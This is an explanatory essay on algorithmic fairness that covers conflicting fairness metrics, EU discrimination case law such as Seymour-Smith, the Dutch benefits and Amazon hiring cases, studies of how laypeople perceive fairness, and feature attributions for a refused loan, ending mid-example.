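| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

People in group a who would not have reoffended are four times as likely to be labelled high-risk as their counterparts in group b, even though the label is equally reliable in both groups. Engineers could raise group b's false positive rate to 0.20 to match. But the program would then wrongly label 160 people in group b as high-risk, as many as it correctly labels high-risk, so the predictive value for that group would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the program's high-risk labels are never wrong.

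Demographic parity fails here too, because the program labels 500 people high-risk in one group and 200 in the other. It could label 200 in each group and keep a predictive value of 0.8 in both, but it would then identify 80 per cent of the reoffenders in group b and only 32 per cent in group a. When base rates differ, demographic parity and equalised odds are compatible only if the program labels reoffenders and non-reoffenders high-risk at the same rate, which would make it useless for predicting reoffending.

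*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella et al., 2026) recounts the best-known dispute of this kind, over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to assess defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. The paper explains that both claims can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates.

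Each metric reflects a different view of fairness, and Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) spell out some of these views in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*. An employer who adopts demographic parity for a hiring program assumes that the outcomes in its records do not show who deserves an interview, perhaps because past prejudice shaped them. If the employer adopts equalised odds instead, it accepts those outcomes as a reason to treat groups differently. Equal calibration, a close relative of equal predictive value, requires a score to mean the same thing for everyone, but this does little to determine how benefits and burdens should be distributed.

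### What a court has to decide

Under EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. It can be justified only under a few exceptions written into the law. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and has no objective justification. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a police force that rejected all applicants shorter than 1.70 metres, a rule that didn't mention sex but excluded most women.

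A claimant first has to show that the law protects the characteristic in the area concerned. In employment, the EU directives cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. In access to goods and services, they cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin. They don't cover low income in any area, so a bank's lending program could fail every fairness metric comparing poorer and richer applicants without breaching the directives.

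The claimant must then produce enough evidence for the court to presume discrimination, after which the burden of proof moves to the defendant. The evidence doesn't have to be statistical. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) cites a German rule that gave job applicants preference if they had done military service. The European Court of Justice needed no statistics to find that the rule disadvantaged women, because only men had to serve. The court still accepted the rule as a way to compensate men for the delay to their careers.

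A defendant can win an indirect discrimination case even after the claimant has proved a disadvantage. Under the proportionality test, the defendant can justify the rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A rule isn't necessary if a less discriminatory one would achieve the same aim.

Suppose a fire service and an insurance office both make applicants carry a heavy dummy up a ladder, and in both places women pass half as often as men. Every comparison of pass rates gives the same result for both employers, but the fire service has a good chance of justifying its test and the insurance office has almost none. None of the three formulas above includes the employer's aim or the alternatives it could have used. Engineers can contribute to the proportionality test, for instance by showing that another program predicts performance equally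 well and rejects fewer women. But a court still has to decide whether a small gain in accuracy is worth a larger disadvantage to one group.

### One set of figures, four courts

Even the size of a disadvantage can depend on how it is described. In 1985 the British government increased the time employees had to work for an employer before they could claim for unfair dismissal, from one year in most firms to two. Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez, both dismissed in 1991 after about fifteen months, argued that the rule discriminated against women. Their case led to the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999). In 1985, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met the two-year condition. Women were therefore about 11 per cent less likely than men to meet it, but about 38 per cent more likely to fall short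 of it.

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb that four US federal agencies published in 1978 as guidance on employee selection. It treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. The British rule passes this test easily, since 68.9 per cent of women and 77.4 per cent of men met its condition, a ratio of 0.89. But 31.1 per cent of women and 22.6 per cent of men *failed* to meet it, and dividing the men's figure by the women's gives 0.73. Someone who applied an 80 per cent cutoff to these failure rates would conclude that the rule needed explaining.

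Both ratios describe the same gap of 8.5 percentage points, and arithmetic alone cannot determine which one matters more. When most people pass, the ratio of success rates tends to look mild. If 99 per cent of men and 96 per cent of women pass a test, the success ratio is 0.97, yet women are four times as likely to fail. When few people pass, the ratio of failure rates tends to look mild instead. A program that shortlists 2 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women has a success ratio of 0.5, while the failure rates are almost identical.

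The parties offered the European Court three possible thresholds. The two women argued that anything more than a minimal difference should count if there were reliable long-term figures for the whole workforce. The British government wanted to require a markedly different impact. The European Commission proposed asking whether the difference was statistically significant. The Court adopted none of these as a numerical test and instead asked whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women could meet the condition. It added that a "lesser but persistent and relatively constant disparity" over a long period might also be enough.

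The Court said that the 1985 figures did not appear, "on the face of it", to show a considerably smaller percentage. Wachter and colleagues go too far in describing this as a ruling that the two-year condition was not indirect discrimination, because the Court left that conclusion to the British judges. The European Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *The Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Indirect Discrimination* (1999), lists what the national court had to assess: the validity of the statistics, the size of the disparity, how long it had lasted, and whether the rule was justified.

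In Britain, the High Court had already found the disparity too small, while the Court of Appeal had found it considerable and unjustified. The House of Lords made the final decision in *Regina v. Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Seymour Smith* (2000). By then the parties agreed that the relevant year was 1991, when the women lost their jobs. The gap had stayed between 7.8 and 8.8 points from 1985 to 1990, then narrowed to 7.1 points in 1991. Lord Slynn and Lord Steyn thought this too small. Lord Nicholls, Lord Goff and Lord Jauncey thought a gap that had lasted so long across the national workforce was considerable, though Lord Nicholls admitted that the figures were "in borderline country".

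The women still lost, because the three judges who found a considerable disparity also found it justified. The government had wanted to encourage employers to recruit, and Lord Nicholls held that it could reasonably have expected the longer qualifying period to help. The evidence for this was modest, with various reports indicating that small percentages of employers might be reluctant to hire because of employment protection law. A private employer would find it harder to justify such a disparity, since the Court's earlier case law requires a company's measures to meet a real need and to be necessary, whereas governments have wide discretion over social policy.

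Lord Nicholls also held that a rule can stop being justified. If experience shows that it doesn't bring the expected benefits, the government may have to repeal it. The greater the disparity, the more diligently the government should check whether the rule is working. A disparity of the same size can therefore be lawful when a rule is new and unlawful some years later.

### Why Wachter and colleagues think fairness can't be automated

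Wachter and colleagues argue that this flexibility, which they call "contextual equality", is deliberate. EU legislators wrote the directives in general terms and left judges to decide, case by case, who has suffered a disadvantage, whom to compare them with, how much disparity is too much, and which evidence counts. In one case the European Court rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule applied to the whole of Germany. A German court accepted figures for Bavaria in a case about Bavarian civil servants. Someone would have to choose the relevant population before a program could automatically compare men with women.

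Courts have seldom set numerical thresholds. They have found a presumption of discrimination where women made up 87 or 89 per cent of the people affected, and an adviser to the European Court once suggested that 60 per cent would probably be too low. In other judgments they have used phrases such as "far more women than men". A company that writes its own threshold into software therefore takes over a decision that belongs to judges and legislators. Wachter and colleagues object that developers have no democratic authority to make that decision and could choose whichever metric makes their system look best.

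This is a strong argument against letting a program decide whether it discriminates, but a weaker one against fixed numbers in general. A legislature has the democratic authority to adopt a numerical threshold for certain uses, though this would produce some bad results in unusual cases. Wachter and colleagues themselves think courts should be more consistent in how they measure disparity, though not in how they interpret it.

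They criticise one common method, which they name "negative dominance", because it protects a minority less the smaller that minority is. Judges using it check whether the protected group makes up most of the people who lose out and a minority of those who benefit. Suppose a company has 100 white and 10 Black employees, and a new rule disadvantages all 10 Black employees and 10 of the white ones. Black people are not a majority of those affected, so the rule passes the test, even though it harms every Black employee and only a tenth of the white ones.

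The Seymour-Smith figures would pass this test too. Men were 61 per cent of the British workforce in 1985, so women made up about 47 per cent of the people excluded by the two-year condition but only about 36 per cent of those who met it. Wachter and colleagues recommend comparing these two percentages, because women's share of the excluded is larger than their share of those who met the condition exactly when women fail it at a higher rate than men. They consider this faithful to the European Court's statement in Seymour-Smith that the "best approach" is to compare the proportions of men and women who can and can't meet a condition.

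The measure they propose, conditional demographic disparity, makes the same comparison among people who share some legitimate attribute R, such as the university department they applied to. Let D(R) be the protected group's share of the rejected applicants with attribute R, and A(R) its share of the accepted ones. There is a disparity if D(R) > A(R).

Wachter and colleagues illustrate it with a classic study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants. In published data for six large departments, women were 46 per cent of rejected applicants but only 32 per cent of admitted applicants. Within departments, the pattern mostly disappeared. One department admitted 82 per cent of its female applicants and 62 per cent of its male applicants, but only 108 women applied there. Many more women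 applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Wachter and colleagues averaged the departments' figures, weighted by number of applicants, and found that women made up 42 per cent of those admitted and 40 per cent of those rejected, a slight advantage for women.

The result depends on treating the choice of department as legitimate. It would look less reassuring if the university had steered women away from the departments with more places, or given fewer places to subjects that women preferred. Similarly, if an employer conditions on unbroken employment, a disparity between men and women in hiring may vanish because more women have taken breaks to look after children. Grazioso and colleagues warn that conditioning on such a proxy can hide the disparity. Choosing R is much like deciding what counts as an objective justification, so it can't be automated either.

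Wachter and colleagues accept this. Their measure gives the size of a disparity without setting a pass mark, and they leave the choice of attributes and thresholds to the courts. They also advise against searching every combination of attributes, since some would show a disparity by chance.

### The Dutch childcare benefits and Amazon cases

Weerts and colleagues test how well fairness metrics match the law on real systems. Their first case is the Dutch tax administration's program for assessing fraud risk in childcare benefit claims. One of the program's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Over about a decade, the administration wrongly accused parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

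The EU's directive on racial equality doesn't cover different treatment based on nationality, even though the use of citizenship looks like direct discrimination. The Dutch data protection authority relied instead on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and on the principle of fairness in data protection law. It found that non-citizens could get higher risk scores and so were more likely to have an official scrutinise their claims. It also pointed out that the administration could have used a less discriminatory factor. Entitlement depended on lawful residence as well as nationality, so the program could have checked whether an applicant was a citizen, a registered EU national or the holder of a valid residence permit.

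Comparing error rates might have alerted the administration to the problem much earlier. But it wouldn't have identified the better variable. That would have meant comparing alternative variables, which is the kind of reasoning a proportionality test requires.

The second case is a program that Amazon was developing to select CVs. It marked applicants down for signs that they were women, such as playing in a women's chess team or attending a women's college. Amazon says it never used the program, so Weerts and colleagues ask what would have happened if a company had deployed it in the EU. They note that the program wasn't necessarily less accurate for women. Amazon had mostly hired men for technical jobs, and equal error rates measured against those hiring decisions would not reveal any prejudice behind them.

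The hypothetical claim might succeed as direct discrimination. The European Court has held that rejecting a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since pregnancy and sex are inseparable. Attendance at a women's college seems almost as closely connected with sex. However, the Court didn't regard country of birth as inseparable from ethnic origin in a Danish case about identity checks on borrowers, and Weerts and colleagues find its case law inconsistent. If a court treated the program as indirect discrimination, the company could try to justify it by pointing to its accuracy. The judges would then need to know what the program was accurate at, which an applicant would find hard to show without access to the data.

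In another of their examples, a measure that cut large pensions affected more men than women. The adviser to the European Court reasoned that this merely reflected men's higher earnings and did not worsen existing inequality, so the measure needed less justification. The formula for demographic parity gives the same result if groups a and b are swapped, but on this reasoning the law doesn't treat them as interchangeable, because one may have a history of disadvantage that the other lacks.

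Adjusting a program to satisfy a metric may also itself be unlawful. Some algorithms equalise outcomes by making the better-off group worse off, but the European Court has held that when a rule discriminates, the disadvantaged group must receive the same benefits as the favoured one until new rules are in place. Other algorithms can achieve demographic parity by setting a lower pass mark for one group. Weerts and colleagues compare this with hiring quotas, which the Court has allowed only when they are flexible. In the US, the Civil Rights Act expressly forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests according to race or sex.

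### The AI Act's silence, and America's retreat

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias, but it doesn't specify how to measure bias or set a numerical threshold for it. Grazioso and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric remains with providers, standards bodies and, ultimately, the courts that interpret discrimination law.

Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, regard the silence as a defect that exposes companies to liability and may deter investment. They propose a public website where companies would post yearly self-assessments. These would include several fairness metrics for each system and a flag showing whether an outside committee had audited the report. Publication would make bad results harder to hide. But the proposal lets users choose the criteria that suit their application, and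 if the published metrics conflicted, a company would still be unsure whether its system was lawful.

It is also unclear which biases a provider should look for. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) introduced controlled biases into the training data of prediction models, using seven datasets on subjects such as income, credit and skin disease. They removed members of the disadvantaged group, changed some of that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, or varied how easily a model could infer group membership from other information. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing people did less harm than researchers usually assume, while wrong outcomes could do much more when group membership was easy to infer. A provider could therefore carefully collect representative data, as the Act requires, and still miss the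 more harmful bias.

A single legal threshold would cause errors of its own. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that fixed cutoffs such as the four-fifths rule raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. If an employer hires three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.67, which fails the rule, but hiring one more woman would bring it to 1. If a company accepts 50 per cent of 50,000 men and 42 per cent of 50,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, which passes, although 4,000 more women would have been accepted at the men's rate. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that take group size into account. These tests handle chance well, but Wachter and colleagues point out that even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant in a very large dataset, so a court would still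 have to decide whether the difference was big enough to matter.

The US has long had a numerical rule of thumb for disparate impact, its nearest equivalent of indirect discrimination, but the federal government has retreated from enforcing that doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints against employers, moved to close cases that rested on disparate impact alone. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive its funding.

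But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed applicants over forty in *Mobley v. Workday* to pursue a collective claim that hiring software had disadvantaged them because of their age. States and cities also have their own rules, such as New York City's requirement that employers have such software audited for bias. The owner of a hiring program with a ratio of 0.7 now faces more legal risk from private plaintiffs than from federal officials, even though the ratio hasn't changed since 2024.

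### Metrics as evidence and as warnings

Fairness metrics can still be useful to lawyers. Traditional discrimination cases often began because someone noticed, for example, a job advertisement that excluded immigrants. But an applicant rejected by a program sees only her own rejection, and may not know that a program was involved. Wachter and colleagues argue that a disparity in automated decisions may be visible only in statistics, so courts, which have largely decided cases without statistics, will need them more. They want developers to build systems that routinely produce these statistics, as an "early warning system" for owners and as common evidence for both sides in court.

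Under EU law, a statistical disparity can help to shift the burden of proof, but it does not necessarily decide the case. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights applied this approach in 2022, when a student complained that face recognition software for online exams often failed to recognise her, apparently because of her dark skin. The Institute presumed discrimination based on her experience and research showing that such software worked less well on darker faces. Her university then had to prove otherwise. In its final decision in 2023, the Institute accepted the university's evidence that the software had not put her at a disadvantage.

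Metrics can also help before anyone has suffered harm. As Grazioso and colleagues note, the EU's definition of indirect discrimination covers a practice that *would* put a group at a disadvantage, so an employer can check a program before using it. A large disparity gives the employer reason to look for its cause and for a less discriminatory alternative, which the employer may later have to discuss in court. A small disparity is some evidence that a claim would fail, if the employer compared the right groups and didn't explain away a larger disparity with a doubtful choice of attributes.

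However, the companies that own or use the systems hold most of the figures. In two cases that Wachter and colleagues cite, the European Court held that rejected applicants had no right to see information about the other candidates. A court may hold a refusal to disclose against the employer, but the applicant first has to suspect discrimination and bring a claim. Unless companies have to compute and disclose these statistics, the evidence will mainly help the companies themselves.

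## Do people judge fairness as the metrics and the law do?

The people affected by a system might find it unfair even if the company published all its fairness statistics and the figures were good. Suppose a bank's program refuses a woman a loan. She may object to the distribution of outcomes, because the program refuses women more often than men. She may object to the procedure, because no person read her application and she can't appeal. Or she may object to her treatment as an individual, because the program marked her down for something unrelated to whether she repays her debts.

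The common fairness metrics measure how outcomes or errors are distributed between groups. A few measure individual treatment, for example by checking whether a bank's decision about a woman would change if its records listed her as a man. None measures whether she can appeal. The law gives some protection in all three areas: group outcomes, individual treatment and procedure. Indirect discrimination law covers distribution between groups, and direct discrimination law covers the reasons for treating someone worse. Procedure falls mostly under other laws, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts fully automated decisions and gives people a qualified right to human intervention and to contest the result.

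### Which distribution do people prefer?

*Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) looks for the fairness metric that best matches ordinary people's judgements. The researchers recruited 100 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site to judge crime predictions and another 100 to judge skin cancer predictions. Each question showed the race, sex and true outcomes of ten imaginary people, along with two equally accurate algorithms' predictions about them. Participants chose the algorithm they considered more discriminatory. The researchers could usually tell within 20 questions which of four metrics best fitted a participant's choices.

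Demographic parity, which requires the same share of positive predictions in each group, fitted the judgements of 80 per cent of participants in the crime scenario and 73 per cent in the cancer scenario. No other metric fitted more than 4 per cent. The researchers had expected people to care about false positives and false negatives in the crime scenario, and about equal accuracy in the cancer scenario.

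One possible reason is that demographic parity is the easiest metric to check, because a participant can do it by counting predictions. To compare false negative rates, she has to find the people in each group who reoffended and count how many of them the algorithm predicted would not. Srivastava and colleagues tested this explanation by showing the calculated disparities to a smaller set of participants. Demographic parity still fitted 17 of 20 participants in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario, so ease of counting may explain part of the medical result.

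Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) got a very different answer from a slower study, *I think this is fair*, in which 30 people without AI training each spent nearly two hours assessing a credit-rating model. Participants decided which features of applicants to protect, such as age or gender, then chose a metric for each feature and the most unfairness they would accept. The results cover 26 participants, because the other four cared about what information the model should use and not about its outcomes. Nobody picked demographic parity in any of the 128 choices of metric. Participants most often chose counterfactual fairness (31 times), which the researchers explained as requiring a person's result to stay the same if one feature changes and nothing else about them does. Participants' own definitions came next, with 28 choices.

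The two studies conflict less than they appear to from these numbers. All four of Srivastava and colleagues' metrics compared groups, so participants who cared mainly about individual treatment could not choose a metric that reflected this. Luo and colleagues offered both group and individual metrics and described the strengths and weaknesses of each. Their participants were mostly young graduates, and too few to show how common any preference is in the population.

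Counterfactual fairness resembles the legal test for direct discrimination, but in this simple form it can miss indirect discrimination. The police force that rejected everyone under 1.70 metres would count as counterfactually fair, because changing a rejected woman's sex in the records, but not her height, wouldn't change the decision.

Luo and colleagues also found that participants were strict. For the most common pairings of feature and metric, participants tolerated an average deviation of between 3 and 6 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent that the American four-fifths rule allows. The comparison is loose, because most of these pairings used metrics that don't compare selection rates, as the four-fifths rule does. The researchers also asked how much "unfairness" participants would accept, and that wording probably discouraged high answers.

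People don't always want equal results. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people, most of them with some technical background, to rate imaginary cancer prediction systems for two unnamed races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A's data was right 88 per cent of the time, and a model trained only on Race B's data 78 per cent. Participants rated three combined systems: one was 88 per cent accurate for both races, one was 83 per cent accurate for both, and one was 88 per cent accurate for A and 78 per cent for B. Participants preferred equal accuracy in the combined system when the separate models were equally accurate, but when the separate models differed, they gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference.

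Tong and colleagues conclude that people accept a disparity if they think it reflects a real difference between the groups. That may be so, but it's odd that participants found a system with 88 per cent accuracy for both races less fair, since it would help Race B without hurting Race A. They may have doubted that such a system was possible, given what they had just read. Their preference for the unequal system over this one was also statistically weak, and only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey finished it and passed the quality checks.

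Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies and found that preferences varied a good deal with the decision being made. In two studies of loans, people thought it fairest to divide the money in proportion to applicants' repayment rates. In a study of criminal justice, they preferred an algorithm with equal false positive rates to one with equal accuracy. No metric was preferred in every setting, and some of the variation comes from which options the researchers offered.

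### Do people understand the metrics?

If participants misunderstand a metric, their approval of it means little. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) presented metrics as rules that a hiring manager had to follow, then tested people on what the rules allowed. Their first survey, of 147 Americans, covered only demographic parity, and the average score was 6.2 out of 9. In the second, they gave each of 349 people one of four rules. The average score was 53 per cent after the researchers removed questions that worked badly. Most of the original questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would have earned nearly half marks.

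People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who hadn't finished high school. In the second survey, people who said they understood the rule scored no better than those who didn't. People who understood a rule better were slightly more likely to dislike it (the correlation was only −0.11), so a company has little reason to treat a lack of complaints as informed consent.

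The hardest rule required equal false negative rates, so the manager had to turn away the same share of qualified men as of qualified women. Several participants couldn't see why a manager would turn away qualified people at all. The rule is mathematically identical to hiring the same share of each group. Luo and colleagues described it in terms of hiring and called it "equal opportunity", and it was their participants' most popular ready-made group metric. The wording probably matters, though the studies also differed in other ways.

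### Inputs, appeals and human decisions

People find it easier to say what information a program should use. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked 576 Americans whether it was fair to base bail decisions on each of ten kinds of information used by COMPAS, the criminal risk program. Among the 196 respondents from Amazon's site, whose answers the paper reports in detail, about 95 per cent approved of using a defendant's current charges and criminal record. But 67 per cent thought it unfair to use the criminal records of family and friends, and 71 per cent said the same of school grades and behaviour. Most respondents called five of the ten kinds unfair, although none of the ten was race or gender.

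In a pilot survey, respondents gave relevance as a reason in 74 per cent of their answers, far more often than any reason connected with discrimination. A program could satisfy a group fairness metric and still count a friend's arrest against a defendant. Discrimination law would prohibit this only if it disadvantaged a protected group without justification. For a European bank or employer, the GDPR comes closer to addressing the respondents' concern, because it requires personal data to be relevant and limited to what is necessary.

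Respondents seemed to disagree more about facts than about values. They rated each kind of information on eight properties, such as whether it was relevant, whether it was private and whether it could cause a defendant to break bail. A single statistical model predicted their fairness verdicts from these ratings with about 88 per cent accuracy, which suggests that people who saw the facts the same way mostly reached the same verdict. They agreed least in their ratings about causes. The researchers hope that data could settle some of these disputes. But people may also decide first that using some information is unfair, and then rate it as irrelevant. Ratings were much the same in a separate survey that didn't mention fairness, which only partly answers this worry.

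Procedure also includes who makes the decision and what happens afterwards. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. The systems' error rates and procedures varied at random. The table shows how much each change raised the probability that a participant would choose a system.

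| Change to the system | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI makes suggestions, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 per cent of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A human decides after AI screens applicants, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| Rejected applicants can have a human review the decision | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
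| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

The bias audit, the only item aimed at differences between groups, influenced choices least. Applicants may think an audit protects people in general, while an appeal could reverse their own rejection.

The value people placed on an appeal hardly changed as wrongful rejections rose from 10 to 30 per cent. The change was well within the margin of 5 percentage points that the researchers had defined in advance as negligible. If people valued appeals only because they correct mistakes, they should have valued them more when the system made more mistakes. Wang and colleagues think that people may value procedure partly as a sign of respect, but they acknowledge that applicants may instead trust an appeal less when the system around it makes many errors.

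The result for human involvement is harder to interpret. When AI screens applicants first and a person chooses among those who pass, no human considers the applicants the AI rejects. Participants still valued this arrangement almost as much as one in which a human makes every decision. They may have missed the difference because the on-screen description was very short, or they may like knowing that a human is involved at some point. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody had to wait or pay for an appeal.

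Laws differ in how well they match these preferences. The GDPR gives individuals a right they can invoke, but only against certain fully automated decisions. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of hiring systems, but applicants can't invoke it themselves. New York City requires employers to have a bias audit and to tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but not to provide that process. The city therefore requires the audit, which job seekers valued least, but not the alternative process, which they valued about twice as much. Applicants can't see disparities between groups for themselves, so there is still a reason to require the audit.

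### Self-interest, identity, stakes and country

In one experiment, people thought an algorithm fairer when it decided in their favour, and this effect was larger than that of describing the algorithm as very biased against particular groups. The experiment, reported in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) by Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu, asked workers on Amazon's site about an algorithm that awarded a valued "Master" status there. According to Starke and colleagues, the effect of a favourable decision appeared mainly among less educated participants.

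Older research on justice, which Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt summarise, found that procedure matters most to people who get a bad result. Together these findings suggest a problem for satisfaction surveys. If a program treats most people well and a minority badly, most respondents will have little reason to look closely at how it works, and the average rating may be high.

Politics and race affect people's judgments of an algorithm most when it favours one group. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,193 Americans, one about job interviews and one about bail (*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, 2025). Some participants read about an algorithm that treated similar people alike whatever their group, while others read about one that favoured either historically disadvantaged or historically privileged groups. Participants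 of all political views, races and genders gave good ratings to equal treatment.

Participants disagreed about the algorithm that favoured disadvantaged groups. In hiring, the more liberal participants were, the more they trusted and supported it. In bail decisions, political differences weren't statistically significant, but non-white participants rated it higher than white participants did. Telling participants about past discrimination made no measurable difference. They also disagreed about who is disadvantaged, and in the bail study white participants were less likely to name racial minorities. Lima and colleagues think US law would probably forbid such an algorithm, while EU law might allow something similar, so neither legal system follows a public consensus.

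Group membership can also affect whether people prefer a human decision-maker. In an American experiment on policing that Starke and colleagues review, Black respondents thought automated decisions were fairer than human ones only when they felt their group lacked representation among the human decision-makers.

When more is at stake, people may care more about accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues offered participants three medical algorithms. The most accurate was right for 89 per cent of women and 99 per cent of men, and the most equal was right for 86 per cent of each. More people chose the most accurate algorithm when it predicted skin cancer than when it predicted how bad someone's flu would be. But the most equal algorithm was less accurate for women as well as for men, so the choice is little evidence of how much accuracy people would give up to help the worse-off group. Starke and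 colleagues also cite a qualitative study whose participants put ethical considerations above accuracy.

There is little evidence on how views of fairness differ between countries. Of the 39 studies in the review, 23 took place in the United States, one in South Korea and one in China. The later journal version, *Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* (2022), covers 58 studies, but claims about what people think is fair still rest largely on Americans who answer online surveys. These claims are a poor basis for predicting how Koreans or Europeans will react to their own laws.

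### How much weight should public judgement have?

Hosseini (2023), in *The Fairness Fair*, argues that researchers should judge fair solutions partly by how people perceive them, not only by criteria that designers find desirable. The case for this is clearest when a public body makes the decision. A defendant can't choose another court the way a job applicant can sometimes apply elsewhere, and a government should be able to justify this power to the people subject to it. Perceptions also matter for practical reasons, since studies in Starke and colleagues' review link perceived unfairness to students' intentions to protest or leave a university, and to applicants' willingness to sue an employer.

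Affected people may also notice things that experts miss. Luo and colleagues used a dataset that experts typically test for fairness on three features: age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. Most of the lay participants chose these too, but 15 of the 26 also wanted to check whether the model penalised applicants based on whether they had a registered telephone. Someone who has filled in many application forms may know good reasons for leaving the telephone field blank.

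*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that studies that use lay opinion to choose between fairness metrics are presented as purely descriptive, yet assume that people are good judges of what is actually fair. Majorities have often approved of discrimination, which is one reason for having laws against it. In 2017, for example, the European Court of Justice held that a customer's objection to an engineer's Islamic headscarf did not make working without one a genuine requirement of the job.

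Opinions can also change with a little information, so the public opinion a legislator can cite depends on what people were told. In one study that Starke and colleagues describe, Americans disliked the use of race and gender in a program that assesses defendants before trial, but their support rose substantially once they learned that including these features could lead to better outcomes for minorities.

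These objections are stronger for some questions than for others. Saha and colleagues' results are a good reason not to choose between fairness metrics by opinion poll. But a person doesn't need to understand false negative rates to say that her friends' arrests shouldn't count against her, or that she wants to be able to appeal. Public preferences can reasonably guide a choice between lawful systems, for example when a city must decide whether to pay for human review or for a small gain in accuracy. They can't justify a system that unlawfully disadvantages a minority.

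If many people object to a program, its owner has a reason to investigate, even if they can't name the metric it fails. High approval is weaker evidence that the program is fair, because most respondents may have received favorable decisions. A survey should therefore report rejected applicants' answers separately.

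## Does an explanation that satisfies an engineer also satisfy a court or a user?

In the experiment by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, job seekers valued a meaningful explanation about twice as much as a bias audit, but people differ over what makes an explanation meaningful. An engineer may offer a list of how much each input contributed to a program's output. A judge is more likely to ask whether a rejected applicant learned enough to contest the decision, and the applicant may mostly want to know what to do differently next time.

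### Four kinds of transparency

The word "transparency" covers at least four things, and a company can provide any of them without the others:

- access to how a model computes: its code, formula or parameters
- documentation: records of what the system is for, which data went into it and how well it did in tests
- notice: telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, or that someone is using one to assess them
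- reasons for a single decision: an account of why this person got this result

When a developer publishes a language model's parameters, anyone can inspect how it computes, but nobody can find out why it preferred one candidate to another by reading billions of numbers. A bank can document its credit program thoroughly and still tell a rejected applicant nothing about her own case. If it only notifies her that it uses AI, she learns even less.

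Much of the engineering research on explanation tries to explain a single output. Two common forms are feature attributions, which assign each input a share of the result, and counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different result.

### Shapley values for a refused loan

Suppose a bank's program approves loan applicants who score at least 57 points. Everyone starts with 55 points and gains half a point for each €1,000 of yearly income. The program then deducts one point per €1,000 of existing debt for people who earn €35,000 or more, and two points for people who earn less. A woman who earns €30,000 and owes €13,000 scores 55 + 15 − 26 = 44, so the program refuses her the loan.

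Shapley values are probably the best-known form of feature attribution. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the participants, and in 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised them in machine learning under the name SHAP. The method needs a reference point, because an income can only lower a score in comparison with some other income. Let the reference be a typical applicant, who earns €40,000, owes €5,000 and scores 70. An engineer replaces the typical applicant's figures with the woman's and records the score for each combination:

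| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (€40,000) | Typical (€5,000) | 70 |
| Hers (€30,000) | Typical (€5,000) | 60 |
| Typical (€40,000) | Hers (€13,000) | 62 |
| Hers (€30,000) | Hers (€13,000) | 44 |

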